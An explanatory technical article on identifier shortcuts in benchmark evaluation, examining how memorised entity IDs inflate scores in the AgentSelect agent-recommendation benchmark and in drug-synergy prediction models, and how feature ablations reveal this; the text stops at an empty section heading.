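# Shortcut learning in benchmark evaluation: how memorised identifiers inflate scores and how feature ablations detect it

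## What an identifier shortcut is and how it raises a score

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, plus a rule for scoring a model's outputs. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and they usually want the score to measure a capability, such as recognising objects or choosing the right tool for a job. The extent to which it does is called construct validity. Sometimes a model can score highly without using that capability, for example by relying on the names and numbers of the items in the test.

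Many benchmarks ask a model about particular *entities*, such as tools, drugs, people or products, or ask it to pick one from a list. The model can receive two kinds of information about an entity. An *identifier*, such as a catalogue number, tells the model which entity it is without describing it. *Content* describes the entity, for example what a tool does or how a drug's atoms fit together. The designers of a tool-selection benchmark want the model to compare each tool's content with the request. But if the same few tools keep turning up as the right answer, a model can score well by memorising their identifiers, which is called an *identifier shortcut*. *AgentSelect* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recommending AI agents, describes this worry as "memorizing popular IDs".

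The simplest identifier is a *one-hot code*, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position marks the entity. With four entities, the codes are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. The codes contain no information about what the entities do, and each differs from every other by the same amount, so a model cannot infer from them that two entities are alike. It can only store how each entity performed in training, which may be enough when the pool is small. *RouteRec* (2026), a study of how to select among four recommender agents, compared one-hot codes with vectors describing each agent's capabilities and found that they performed similarly. The experiment had only 500 users with one recorded choice each, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, when the same four agents appear in training and testing, a model can use a description as just another label, and the paper concludes that such a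 pool cannot meaningfully test whether a model generalises from capabilities.

Identifier shortcuts are a kind of *shortcut learning*, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is very close to an identifier shortcut. A model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make reasonable predictions from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia while hardly using the image of the lungs. Here the hospital is the entity and the token is its identifier.

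A *feature ablation* is an experiment that removes or alters one kind of input and measures how the score changes. To look for an identifier shortcut, researchers compare the full model with an *identifier-only* condition, which keeps the identifiers and drops the content, and a *content-only* condition, which does the reverse. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used the same logic to study Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He showed that the horse was responding to involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

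### A formula for where the score comes from

Suppose a model receives a query *q*, which might be a written request, and has to rank a set of entities. It gives each entity *a* a number and sorts by that number. A simple version of the calculation is

$$s(q,a) = b_a + u(q)\cdot v_a + w(q,d_a)$$

The popularity term $b_a$ is a single number stored for entity *a*. It is high if *a* was often the right answer in training, and it is the same for every query.

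The association term $u(q)\cdot v_a$ also depends on the query. The function $u$ turns the query into a list of numbers, which might measure how much the query is about travel and how much it is about cooking. The vector $v_a$ is a list of the same length that the model stores for entity *a*. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products gives a high value when *a* was often right for queries of this kind. The model looks up $v_a$ by the entity's identifier and needs no description of the entity.

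The matching term $w(q,d_a)$ compares the query with the description $d_a$. Because $w$ is the same function for every entity, it can score a description written after training ended.

The formula is a fair guide to what an ablation is meant to separate, though neural networks rarely keep these parts separate. Its memorised half comes from recommender systems. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) predicted a viewer's rating of a film by adding an overall average, a bias for the film, a bias for the viewer, and a dot product of two learned vectors. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above the average, and a critical viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 below it. This gives an estimate of 3.9 stars before the sum includes anything about the film's genre or Joe's taste. They add that such biases tend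 to capture much of the observed signal.

Memorised terms don't help rank a new entity, because its $b_a$ and $v_a$ have not been trained and keep the software's default values. Koren and colleagues call this the cold start problem. They consider methods based purely on past behaviour generally more accurate than content-based methods, but consider content-based methods better for new products and new users. Only the matching term can rank an unseen entity by how well its description fits the query, and training does not guarantee that it will. A description that never changes identifies an entity as well as a number does, so a flexible model may memorise the text of $d_a$ without learning how descriptions in general relate to queries.

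### Why an ordinary test split does not expose it

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random share of the data before training. The test queries are new to the model, but most of the entities also appear in the training data. For example, if 10,000 queries have their answers among ten tools, practically every tool will have appeared many times in training.

The association term can also work on new queries. Suppose tool 7 was the right answer to most travel queries in training, and the model then receives a travel query with unfamiliar wording. The function $u$ places it near the old travel queries, so $v_7$ gives tool 7 a high score and puts it at the top of the list. This is real generalisation, because the model has handled a sentence it had not seen before, but it used no information about what tool 7 does.

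Unlike an overfitted model, which fits its training examples but does badly on held-out ones, a model that uses an identifier shortcut can do well on both. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction in their classification of decision rules, where a shortcut passes a random test set and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network scored very well on similar pictures but dropped to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Its score on the random test set could not reveal this, since a network that had learned shape would also have scored highly.

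Random splits are still common. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) surveyed 50 papers from the reproducibility track of the field's main conference and found random splits in 11 of them, more than any other method. Another 29 did not report how they split the data.

Testing on a second dataset helps only if the shortcut fails there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They ranked models by accuracy on several datasets and, separately, by how little the models relied on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that stands close to the question's words in the passage. They then measured agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.81 for TriviaQA but only 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, far below the 0.70 for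 held-out data from the training dataset. Part of the explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. Those shortcuts mostly concern wording, but the same reasoning applies to identifiers. The memorised $b_a$ and $v_a$ would be just as useful on a second tool benchmark built on the same catalogue of tools.

### A worked example with ten entities

A benchmark might have ten entities and one right answer per query. Entity A is right for 40% of queries, B for 20% and C for 10%, and the other seven share the remaining 30% equally. A ranker with only the popularity term returns the same list for every query, with A first, B second and C third. Its first result is right for 40% of queries, and its top three include the right answer for 70%. A reader who assumed that chance level was 10% would see 40% as a good sign of skill.

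If the test set is changed so that every entity is the correct answer equally often, the same popularity-only ranker gets 10% at rank one and 30% within the top three, the same as a random order. Recommender researchers use such test sets. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* that a random split leaves the training and test data biased toward the same popular items, and they build test sets with a uniform distribution of items instead. Recommender researchers also use the popularity-only ranker as a baseline, usually called MostPop, which *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* describes as simple but strong.

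Balancing the test set stops a ranker from gaining by memorising which entities are popular, but it does less about memorised associations between entities and topics. Suppose half the queries concern travel and half cooking. A is the right answer for 80% of the travel queries and none of the cooking ones. B is the right answer for 40% of the cooking queries and C for 20%, and neither is ever the right answer for travel. The other seven entities share the remaining queries, so the overall percentages are unchanged. A ranker that has memorised these associations puts A first for travel and B first for cooking, and is right at rank one for 60% of all queries. If every entity is then made the right answer equally often, while keeping its own mix of travel and cooking queries, the ranker still gets 20%, twice the chance level, without using any descriptions.

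### How the ranking metrics respond

Benchmarks that ask for a ranked list usually report one or more of three metrics. *Hit@k* is the share of queries with at least one correct entity in the top *k*. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average over queries of one divided by the position of the first correct entity (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third). *nDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) counts every correct entity in the top ten but gives less weight to those further down. A correct entity at position *i* adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. Dividing the total by the highest total possible for that query gives a score between 0 and 1.

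For the popularity-only ranker in the ten-entity example, the metrics come out as follows.

| Metric | Original test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Hit@3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Hit@10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MRR | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Hit@10 is useless here because a list of ten contains all ten entities. The nDCG@10 of 0.45 is the score of a random order. That floor depends on the number of candidates. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a recommendation paper, ranks 500 candidates with one correct item among them, so a random order would score about 0.009 on nDCG@10. A high score on a short list may therefore reflect very little skill of any kind.

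When a query has several correct answers, Hit@k is the easiest of the three metrics to raise by returning popular entities, because it needs only one correct entity in the top k. Suppose each query has five correct entities, and one very popular entity is among the five for 90% of queries. A ranker that includes this entity in every top ten, and gets nothing else right, has a Hit@10 of 0.90. If the entity is always in tenth place, MRR and nDCG@10 are both about 0.09. Putting it first raises MRR to 0.90, because MRR counts only the first correct entity, but raises nDCG@10 to only 0.31, because the ranker has missed the other four. A high Hit@k with a much lower nDCG is therefore a reason to suspect that a model relies on popularity, though a model that finds one good match by reading descriptions and misses the rest would produce the same pattern.

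Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because software libraries can compute the same metric differently. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, ran ten libraries on the same predictions and test data. Most gave a hit rate of 0.475, but one gave 1.15 because it calculated the average number of hits instead of a share of users, which cannot exceed 1. One library reported an nDCG of 0.463, where most reported 0.093, because it omitted the normalisation. Differences this large would hide most ablation effects, so all conditions of an ablation have to be scored with the same code.

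### How it differs from leaked test questions

An identifier shortcut differs from contamination, although the two are easy to confuse. In contamination, test questions leak into the training data, where a model can memorise them with their answers. Using fresh questions or removing the duplicates from the training data eliminates that advantage. Neither step eliminates an identifier shortcut, which requires only that the entities recur. Detecting it requires entities the model has never seen, or an ablation that separates identifier from content. In the ten-entity example, the ranker with memorised associations would still be right 60% of the time even if every test query were new.

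## Recommending AI agents: the AgentSelect ablation

AgentSelect, whose designers worried about "memorizing popular IDs", tests whether a recommender can choose an AI agent for a request written in ordinary language. An agent here is a language model, called the backbone, plus a set of tools the model can call. One example on the project's website, *AgentSelectBench*, combines the model Qwen2.5-72B with four tools, two of them named family_relation_finder and genealogy_query. The recommender ranks candidate agents without running them, using the request and the text and ID numbers of each candidate's model and tools. Shi and colleagues assembled 111,179 requests and 107,721 agents from more than 40 sources.

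In this benchmark, both agents and their individual components have identifiers. A particular combination of model and tools may occur only once, while the same model and tools appear in many other combinations. A recommender can therefore memorise a good deal about an agent's components even when it has nothing to memorise about the agent as a whole.

### Where the right answers come from

Part I covers language models without tools. Shi and colleagues used published evaluations and leaderboards to rank models for each query, and counted the top ten as correct. There are 23,073 queries and 231 models, so the average model is a correct answer for about 1,000 queries.

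Some of these sources publish only a model's average score on a whole dataset. For these, Shi and colleagues selected a varied sample of the dataset's questions and gave each one the dataset-level preference. They state that the sampling is not meant to recover how models did on individual questions. A recommender can then do well by recognising which test a question comes from and recalling the models that lead on that test. There are few tests to recognise, since more than 75% of the queries in one of Part I's two portions come from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

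Part II covers toolkits. Each query has a single right answer, which combines the reference toolkit from an existing tool-use benchmark with a placeholder for the model. This part contains 76,197 queries and 47,949 toolkits.

Part III, the subject of the ablation, combines models with tools. No existing source recorded which combinations suited which request, so Shi and colleagues generated the answers. Retrievers trained on Parts I and II selected models and tools for each query, a program combined them into candidate agents, and a language model judged whether each combination was plausible. Five combinations per query count as correct. Shi and colleagues call them "pseudo-positives", since nobody ran the agents to check that they were the best choice. The 11,909 queries have 59,545 answers in total, and Part III has 59,541 agents, so almost every agent counts as correct for only one query.

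### The leaderboard

The table shows nDCG@10 for four of the recommenders that Shi and colleagues tested.

| | Part I | Part II | Part III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 231 | 47,949 | 59,541 |
| Right answers per query | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.934 | 0.066 | 0.000 |
| GenRec | 0.940 | 0.541 | 0.278 |
| TF-IDF two-tower | 0.711 | 0.963 | 0.834 |
| KaLM, without AgentSelect training | 0.016 | 0.813 | 0.619 |

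Matrix factorisation, described in the previous section, uses memorised biases and vectors. GenRec gives every agent its own token and outputs the tokens of the agents it recommends. A two-tower model uses one network to turn the query into a vector and another to do the same for the agent, then scores the pair by how well the vectors match. This version represents text with TF-IDF, which gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. KaLM is a general-purpose model for comparing texts, used here as released.

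Matrix factorisation does very well where the same 231 agents recur constantly and fails where agents rarely recur. In their ICML abstract, Shi and colleagues call ID-based interaction methods "fragile" when agents rarely recur. GenRec's errors fit that account, since 80% of the agents it recommends in Part II and 71% in Part III appeared in its training data.

The methods differ in how they handle the query as well as the agent, so the comparison is not a clean test of identifiers against descriptions. According to the appendix, every recommender received the same core inputs: the query, the model's text, the tools' text and the ID numbers of both. Matrix factorisation also learned a vector for each training query's ID. A test query has no such vector, so the program averaged the vectors of the three training queries with the most similar wording. The other recommenders in the table read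 the query directly. In Part III, the neighbours' right answers are almost never right for the new query, so some of the collapse may come from this substitute vector.

A score of 0.000 is worse than guessing. The appendix gives a pool of 1,000 candidates, and with five right answers among them, a random order would average about 0.008. One plausible reason is that agents that appeared as right answers in training get high scores and fill the top ten, while the right agents for the new query keep values close to their initial ones.

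The Part I results also don't show that memorised IDs beat a model with access to text. The two-tower model scored 0.711 after training on all three parts together. When Shi and colleagues trained it on Parts I and II alone, it scored 0.946 on Part I, slightly more than matrix factorisation. They suggest that training on Part III makes the model favour combined agents, which Part I's answer key counts as wrong. KaLM's score of 0.016 is more informative about Part I. It is close to the 0.010 of a random order because, as the appendix explains, the "text" of a backbone model is only its name. A name contains very little that a text-matching model can connect to an exam question, so a high score on Part I has to come mostly from remembered results.

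The pool of 1,000 also affects all these numbers. According to *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), ranking against a sample of wrong answers makes it easier for the right one to get near the top. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If the pool is an even sample of all 107,721 agents, a right answer with 500 agents above it in the full catalogue will have only about five above it in the pool:

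$$500 \times \frac{999}{107{,}720} \approx 4.6$$

Two methods may also change order when they are scored on the full catalogue instead of a sampled pool. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) starts from Rendle and Krichene's argument that sampled metrics are "inconsistent" with full-catalogue ones, even on average. A narrow lead in a pool of 1,000 might therefore disappear in the full catalogue. Anyone rerunning the baselines should also check the pool size, because the sample command on *AgentSelectBench* sets it to 100.

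### The ablation table

To find out what the two-tower model relies on, Shi and colleagues trained the TF-IDF version on Part III alone, with different inputs removed, and tested it on held-out Part III data. Every condition kept the query text. The last column gives each condition's nDCG@10 as a share of the full model's.

| Agent features kept | Hit@10 | MRR | nDCG@10 | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
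| All: text and IDs | 0.9830 | 0.9453 | 0.9344 | 100% |
| All except model ID | 0.9811 | 0.9393 | 0.9284 | 99.4% |
| All except tool ID | 0.9850 | 0.9447 | 0.9287 | 99.4% |
| Text only (no IDs) | 0.9826 | 0.9436 | 0.9260 | 99.1% |
| IDs only (no text) | 0.9749 | 0.9277 | 0.9127 | 97.7% |
| Tool ID only | 0.9583 | 0.8997 | 0.8692 | 93.0% |
| Model ID only | 0.9610 | 0.7920 | 0.6142 | 65.7% |

The score without the model ID is 0.9287 in the paper's discussion but 0.9284 in its table, a difference that doesn't affect any conclusions. In the table, 0.9287 is the score without the tool ID.

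Dropping a feature measures what it adds when everything else is still available, while keeping only that feature measures how much the model can do with it alone. The two IDs are informative on their own, since the model reaches 0.9127 with them and no text. Dropping both lowers the full model's score by only 0.0084 because the text already supplies nearly everything they could add. Similarly, the model reaches 0.9260 with text alone, and dropping the text lowers the full model's score by 0.0217. This is *redundancy*, meaning that either kind of input is enough for a high score, so removing one changes little.

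The gap between the two measurements is clearest for the tool ID. Removing it from the full model lowers the score by only 0.0057, but adding it to a model that has only the model ID raises the score by 0.2985, from 0.6142 to 0.9127. A reader could not have inferred the second number from the first four rows of the table alone.

On Part III, the ablated model scores 0.9127 from IDs, while matrix factorisation scores 0.000. This is probably because the ablated model receives IDs for components, which recur even though whole agents almost never do. It can learn that a certain tool tends to be right for requests about family history, then apply that association to a combination it has never seen. This is the association term from the previous section's formula, applied to components.

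### Splitting the credit between text and IDs

When two inputs overlap this much, the credit each one gets depends on which the model receives first. If text comes first, it gets 0.9260 and the IDs get the remaining 0.0084. If the IDs come first, they get 0.9127 and the text gets 0.0217. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each input's credit over all possible orders, in this case two.

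The calculation needs one number that the ablation did not measure, the score with neither text nor IDs. With no information about the agents the model could only guess, so zero is a reasonable assumption. The two shares are then

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9260 - 0) + (0.9344 - 0.9127)\big] = 0.474$$

$$\phi_{\text{IDs}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9127 - 0) + (0.9344 - 0.9260)\big] = 0.461$$

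Text accounts for 50.7% of the total and IDs for 49.3%. The assumed floor hardly affects the comparison, because raising it reduces both shares by the same amount. Even an implausibly high floor of 0.5 would leave 0.224 for text and 0.211 for IDs.

With the text removed, the same calculation attributes 0.584 of the 0.9127 to the tool ID and 0.329 to the model ID. This supports the paper's observation that a tool's identity is much more informative than a model's. The text's contribution can't be split this way because no condition keeps only the tools' text or only the model's.

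### Which conclusions the table supports

Shi and colleagues conclude from the ablation that the recommender does not need IDs, which matters in practice because a newly released tool has no trained ID. The table supports this for the kind of data they tested, since the model keeps 99.1% of its score without any IDs.

AgentSelect also concludes that its benchmark is "not trivially solvable by memorizing discrete identifiers", because IDs alone fall 2.3% short of the full model. Whether that makes the benchmark trivial depends on what the word means, since the model still has to learn which IDs go with which requests. But a recommender without any agent descriptions scores nearly as well as the full model, which is the outcome the ablation was supposed to rule out.

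The conclusion that text is the "dominant driver" of capability matching is too strong, because the Shapley shares are almost equal. Text looks more important when the models are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect 1. The shortfall is 0.0656 for the full model, 0.0740 for the text-only model and 0.0873 for the IDs-only model, so removing the IDs increases it by 13% and removing the text increases it by 33%. If these differences are stable, text has a real advantage, but one far too small to call dominant.

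It is hard to know whether the ablation results are stable, because Shi and colleagues report means over five random seeds with no measure of spread. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of model trained on the same part of the data scores 0.9410 instead of 0.9344, which gives a rough indication of the spread. This difference of 0.0066 may come from a different run or a different held-out split, but it is larger than the drop from removing the model ID (0.0060) or the tool ID (0.0057). Hit@10 rises slightly when the tool ID is removed. *RouteRec*, the study of how to choose among recommender agents, is more cautious with a similar problem. It reports standard deviations over three seeds and does not rank features by importance, because the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

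The gap of 0.0133 between text only and IDs only is about twice that rough indication. The difference is probably real, but the table gives no way to test it.

### Text that works as an identifier

A bigger difficulty is that the text-only condition still contains identifiers. The appendix specifies that a model's text is its name, while a tool's text is its name followed by its description. Removing the model ID therefore removes a number but leaves the name. Shi and colleagues interpret the small drop as evidence that the ranker can recover preferences from "textual capability descriptions", but the text for backbone models contained no descriptions. The example on *AgentSelectBench* does include a description of Qwen2.5, with its release date and context length, so a future ablation could use descriptions and omit names.

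Tools do have descriptions, but TF-IDF makes it easy to use those as labels too. A common form of the weight for a word in a text is

$$\text{weight} = \text{(times the word occurs in the text)} \times \log\frac{\text{number of texts}}{\text{number of texts containing the word}}$$

A word that occurs in only one tool's text gets the largest possible value for the second factor. If "genealogy" appears in one description out of thousands, its entry in the vector works almost like the 1 in a one-hot code, and the network can use it to memorise that tool's results. The drug-synergy experiments in the next section examine this use of descriptions more directly.

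The held-out data cannot show whether the text-only model's score of 0.9260 comes from comparing meanings, remembering rare words, or both. Untrained IDs carry no information, so the IDs-only score of 0.9127 implies that most of the components in the test were also in the training data. The text-only model was therefore trained on most of the same words, paired with the same kinds of request.

KaLM was not trained on AgentSelect, so it could not have memorised the benchmark's associations, yet it scored 0.619 on Part III and 0.813 on Part II. A recommender can therefore score fairly well by comparing texts. It is still unclear how much of the trained two-tower model's score comes from comparing texts too.

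### The model-ID-only result

Given only the model ID, the recommender puts at least one right answer in its top ten for 96.1% of queries, but its nDCG@10 is only 0.614. Shi and colleagues call this "a popularity-style shortcut". A high hit rate with a low nDCG fits that description, as the previous section explained, but plain popularity is an unlikely cause because of how Part III was constructed.

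Practically every Part III agent is the right answer to exactly one query. A backbone model that is common among the right answers is therefore just as common in the catalogue, and among the wrong candidates too if the pool is an even sample. A recommender that always ranked the most popular model first would fill its top ten with agents built on that model, and nearly all of them would be wrong. The model-ID-only recommender averages 3.3 right answers in its top ten, so it has probably memorised which backbone models go with which kinds of request, rather than just which models are popular.

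Another possibility is that text affected the order of tied agents. When the model ID is the only input, all agents with the same backbone get the same score, so something else has to decide their order. In the pipeline described in the appendix, the recommender reorders the top 200 candidates and the other 800 keep the order a retriever gave them. If tied agents also kept the retriever's order, and the retriever had used text, then text would have influenced a condition that was supposed to exclude it. Breaking ties at random would rule this out.

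### Labels made by a retriever

All of these scores measure agreement with Part III's answer key, which retrievers produced. If a retriever follows a pattern, such as adding the same search tool to every request that mentions news, the answer key will contain that pattern, and a recommender that memorises the tool's ID can reproduce it. This makes strong results from IDs less surprising. Strong results from text are also less surprising, because a retriever that compares texts will tend to select agents whose text resembles the request.

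Shi and colleagues defend the labels on the grounds that a model can learn them. A model trained on Parts I and II scores 0.491 on Part III, and adding Part III to the training data raises the score to 0.834. Random labels would not produce such a gain, but labels with consistent mistakes could, because a model can learn those as easily as correct labels.

Running the agents is a better check, and the paper does this on a small scale. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 Part III queries, took the agents that the two-tower model ranked 1st, 4th, 7th, 10th and 13th, and deployed them with simulated tools. Human reviewers, assisted by a language model, then ranked the five results by quality. The top-ranked agent also performed best in 36.4% of cases, compared with 23.6% for a random order, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (23.6–49.1% and 12.7–34.5%). The rank correlation between recommendation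 and performance was 0.225, where 1 is perfect agreement, with an interval of 0.111 to 0.336, which excludes zero.

The ranking therefore gives some information, though weak, about which agents work. Shi and colleagues note that the five candidates are hard to tell apart because they all came from near the top of the same list. But a recommender that agrees closely with the answer key will put most of the five "right" agents in the first few places and mostly "wrong" ones from 7th place down. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the labels themselves, which predict performance only loosely.

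In a separate benchmark, *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) based all the labels on running the agents. They collected nearly 10,000 agents from public platforms and ran 20 of them on each of 2,952 tasks. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5, and an agent counted as a correct answer for a task if it scored 4 or more. The best of 13 search methods, a retriever designed to find tools, reached an nDCG@10 of 0.317. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores to a gap between how well an agent's description resembles a task and how well the agent performs it.

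That figure is not directly comparable with AgentSelect's, because the methods had to search the whole collection instead of a pool of 1,000. Wu and colleagues also used text-based retrievers to decide which 20 agents to run, so their labels depend partly on text similarity. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a score of 0.93 on Part III reflects near-perfect skill at choosing agents that work.

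### Editing the agents

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the recommender's scores respond to changes in an agent. For each of 100 queries, they took an agent with the capabilities the query required and made one edit to it. The table shows the average drop in score, the average number of ranking places lost, and how often the original agent scored higher than the edited one.

| Edit | Score drop | Places lost | Original preferred |
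|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a key tool | 0.054 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Remove a secondary tool | 0.060 | 1.7 | 64% |
| Add an irrelevant tool | 0.083 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Add a redundant tool | −0.029 | −0.1 | 44% |
| Swap in a lower-ranked model | 0.024 | 1.3 | 92% |

The recommender usually scores an agent lower when an irrelevant tool is added, but adding a redundant tool does not consistently raise or lower the score. A model that had memorised only each tool's overall popularity would probably score the two kinds of addition similarly. The difference is therefore further evidence that the ranking depends on how well an agent fits the request.

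The results are less convincing for missing capabilities. An agent without a key tool often cannot do the job, yet the recommender scored the complete agent higher in only 64% of cases. That rate was not significantly different from chance in the paper's test, although the average drop in score was significant. Removing a secondary tool had practically the same effect as removing a key one, whereas a recommender that matched tools to the request should have penalised the loss of a key tool much more.

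The results also vary a lot between the five runs. The 64% has a standard deviation of 16.7 percentage points, whereas runs of 100 independent queries would give about 5. The figures seem to come from runs of only five comparisons each, because results of 40, 60, 60, 80 and 80% would produce exactly this mean and standard deviation, and the other rows fit the same pattern. If so, each percentage is based on 25 comparisons.

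None of the edits separates identifiers from content. Removing a tool removes its ID, name and description together, and swapping the backbone changes both the model's ID and its name. A recommender that had memorised which tool IDs go with which requests would also penalise an irrelevant tool. The 92% for swapped models could also come from memorised IDs, since the model-ID-only condition suggests that the recommender can learn from IDs which backbones suit a query. Repeating the edits on the IDs-only model would test this. If it responded in the same way, the edits would be no evidence that the recommender uses descriptions.

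### Agents from other catalogues

The paper's best evidence against memorised identifiers comes from agents outside the benchmark. Shi and colleagues sampled listings from MuleRun, a public marketplace for AI agents, inferred five to ten basic tools from each description, and set every agent's backbone to GPT-5. They then wrote requests that each pointed to one agent, such as a request for a cyberpunk portrait of a dog. Training on AgentSelect raised the nDCG@10 of EasyRec, a text-comparison model built for recommendation, from 0.549 to 0.587. Its first choice was right in 40.0% of cases, up from 35.6%.

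Remembering which agents were right in AgentSelect does not help here, because the MuleRun agents were not in the training data. The backbone cannot help rank the candidates either, because it is the same for all of them. The improvement must come from learning something more general about matching requests to descriptions. However, it is small, and the recommender had reached most of its final score before any training on AgentSelect. The experiment also used a different recommender from the ablation. It shows that a model can learn transferable matching from AgentSelect, but not how much the two-tower model relied on such matching when it scored 0.934.

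A team with some of the same members repeated the test on a larger scale. In *Adapting Embedding Models for Agent Capability Retrieval*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three text-comparison models on AgentSelect and tested them on 59 MuleRun agents with 1,080 queries. They also used 50 entries from ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, which are packages of instructions that a language model can load when needed. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after training.

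| Model | MuleRun before | MuleRun after | ClawHub before | ClawHub after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyRec | 0.745 | 0.820 | 0.685 | 0.770 |
| BGE-base | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.810 | 0.887 |
| KaLM-v1.5 | 0.647 | 0.735 | 0.602 | 0.716 |

All six scores rise, by 0.03 to 0.11, which makes the transfer much more credible than the first MuleRun result alone did. EasyRec starts at 0.745 here but started at 0.549 in the earlier paper, so the two MuleRun test sets differ in difficulty and only the gains within each paper are comparable. BGE-base without AgentSelect training beats KaLM with it on both catalogues, so the choice of text model matters about as much as the training.

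Two design choices probably make the results somewhat better than they would be in practice. Chen and colleagues chose the best training checkpoint for each catalogue using 10% of that catalogue's queries, and they acknowledge that a stricter test would have chosen it on AgentSelect alone. GPT-5.4 also generated each ClawHub query from the profile of the skill that was the correct answer. The prompt discouraged copying phrases, but the queries are still likely to resemble the profile more than a real user's would.

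Chen and colleagues also varied the text that represents each skill. The untrained EasyRec model scored 0.666 on ClawHub when given each skill's name and description, and 0.669 when given every field of the skill's documentation, which was 2.6 times as much text. Both versions include the name, so the experiment cannot separate the name's effect from the description's.

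## Predicting drug synergy: replacing molecular features with identity codes

The AgentSelect ablation could not show whether the recommender compared descriptions with requests or used rare words as labels. Drug-discovery researchers have examined the same problem in models that predict *synergy*, where two drugs together have a stronger effect than their separate effects would suggest. These models receive detailed information about each drug's chemistry. In *One-hot news*, Çandır, Kuru and colleagues (2026) replaced that information in five published models with one-hot codes, which identify each drug without describing it. The predictions were about as accurate as before, but only when the drugs in the test had also appeared in training.

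### The task and its inputs

Each example consists of two drugs and a *cell line*, a population of cancer cells that laboratories grow and share. The model has to predict a synergy score, which researchers measure by treating the cells with both drugs at several doses. There are several ways to define the score. One of the simplest, the Bliss score, assumes that drugs without synergy act independently:

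$$s_{\text{Bliss}} = V_a V_b - V_{ab}$$

Here $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the fractions of cells that survive each drug alone, and $V_{ab}$ is the fraction that survives both. If 60% survive drug A and 50% survive drug B, then 30% should survive the pair if the drugs act independently. If only 10% do, the Bliss score is 0.20. The expected effect is calculated differently for other scores, such as Loewe.

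Laboratories can test only a small fraction of the possible drug combinations. For example, a library of about 12,000 drugs that have reached clinical trials contains about 72 million pairs (Bertin, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, *RECOVER*, 2022). A laboratory could use a model that predicted synergy well to choose which pairs to test first.

Most models describe a drug by its chemical structure, often as a *fingerprint*, a list of zeros and ones that records which fragments the molecule contains. They describe a cell line by its *gene expression*, the activity of several hundred or several thousand genes in untreated cells. Models use structure because drugs with similar structures often have similar biological effects, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A review of deep learning approaches for drug synergy prediction in cancer*. A model could therefore estimate how a new drug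 behaves from drugs that resemble it, which it could not do with one-hot codes.

### Earlier comparisons with one-hot codes

In a small appendix experiment, Bertin and colleagues compared fingerprints with one-hot codes by training a network on 95 drugs in a single breast cancer cell line. They measured R², the share of the variation in synergy scores that the predictions account for. R² was 0.242 with both inputs, 0.232 with fingerprints alone and 0.230 with one-hot codes alone. The one-hot result had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so the experiment could not distinguish the three conditions. They concluded that the identity of the drugs was enough to achieve much of the model's performance.

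They also tried *shuffling*, which gives each drug another drug's features. On a random split, it hardly reduced R² (from 0.242 to 0.237). But when one drug in each test pair was new, shuffling reduced R² from 0.196 to 0.086. The model had evidently learned something from chemical structure that the random split did not reveal.

A year later, Baptista, Ferreira and Rocha (2023), in *A systematic evaluation of deep learning methods*, found a much larger benefit from real features. They used NCI-ALMANAC, a US National Cancer Institute dataset covering about 100 drugs and 60 cell lines. Drug features raised R² by 41% over a model given only identifiers. They split the data randomly and only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary across splits, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to noise.

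For cell lines, however, one-hot codes did about as well as some versions of the gene-expression data. Baptista and colleagues suggested that the models might be using gene expression mainly to tell the cell lines apart.

They also calculated which inputs most influenced one prediction, for the drugs topotecan and gefitinib. Some of topotecan's influential fragments are known to affect how it binds to its target. Most of gefitinib's are not directly involved in binding, and may have been influential because they distinguish gefitinib from the other drugs in the dataset. This kind of analysis cannot show how a model uses a fragment, since even a fragment with a real biological function can also identify the drug.

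### One-hot codes in five published models

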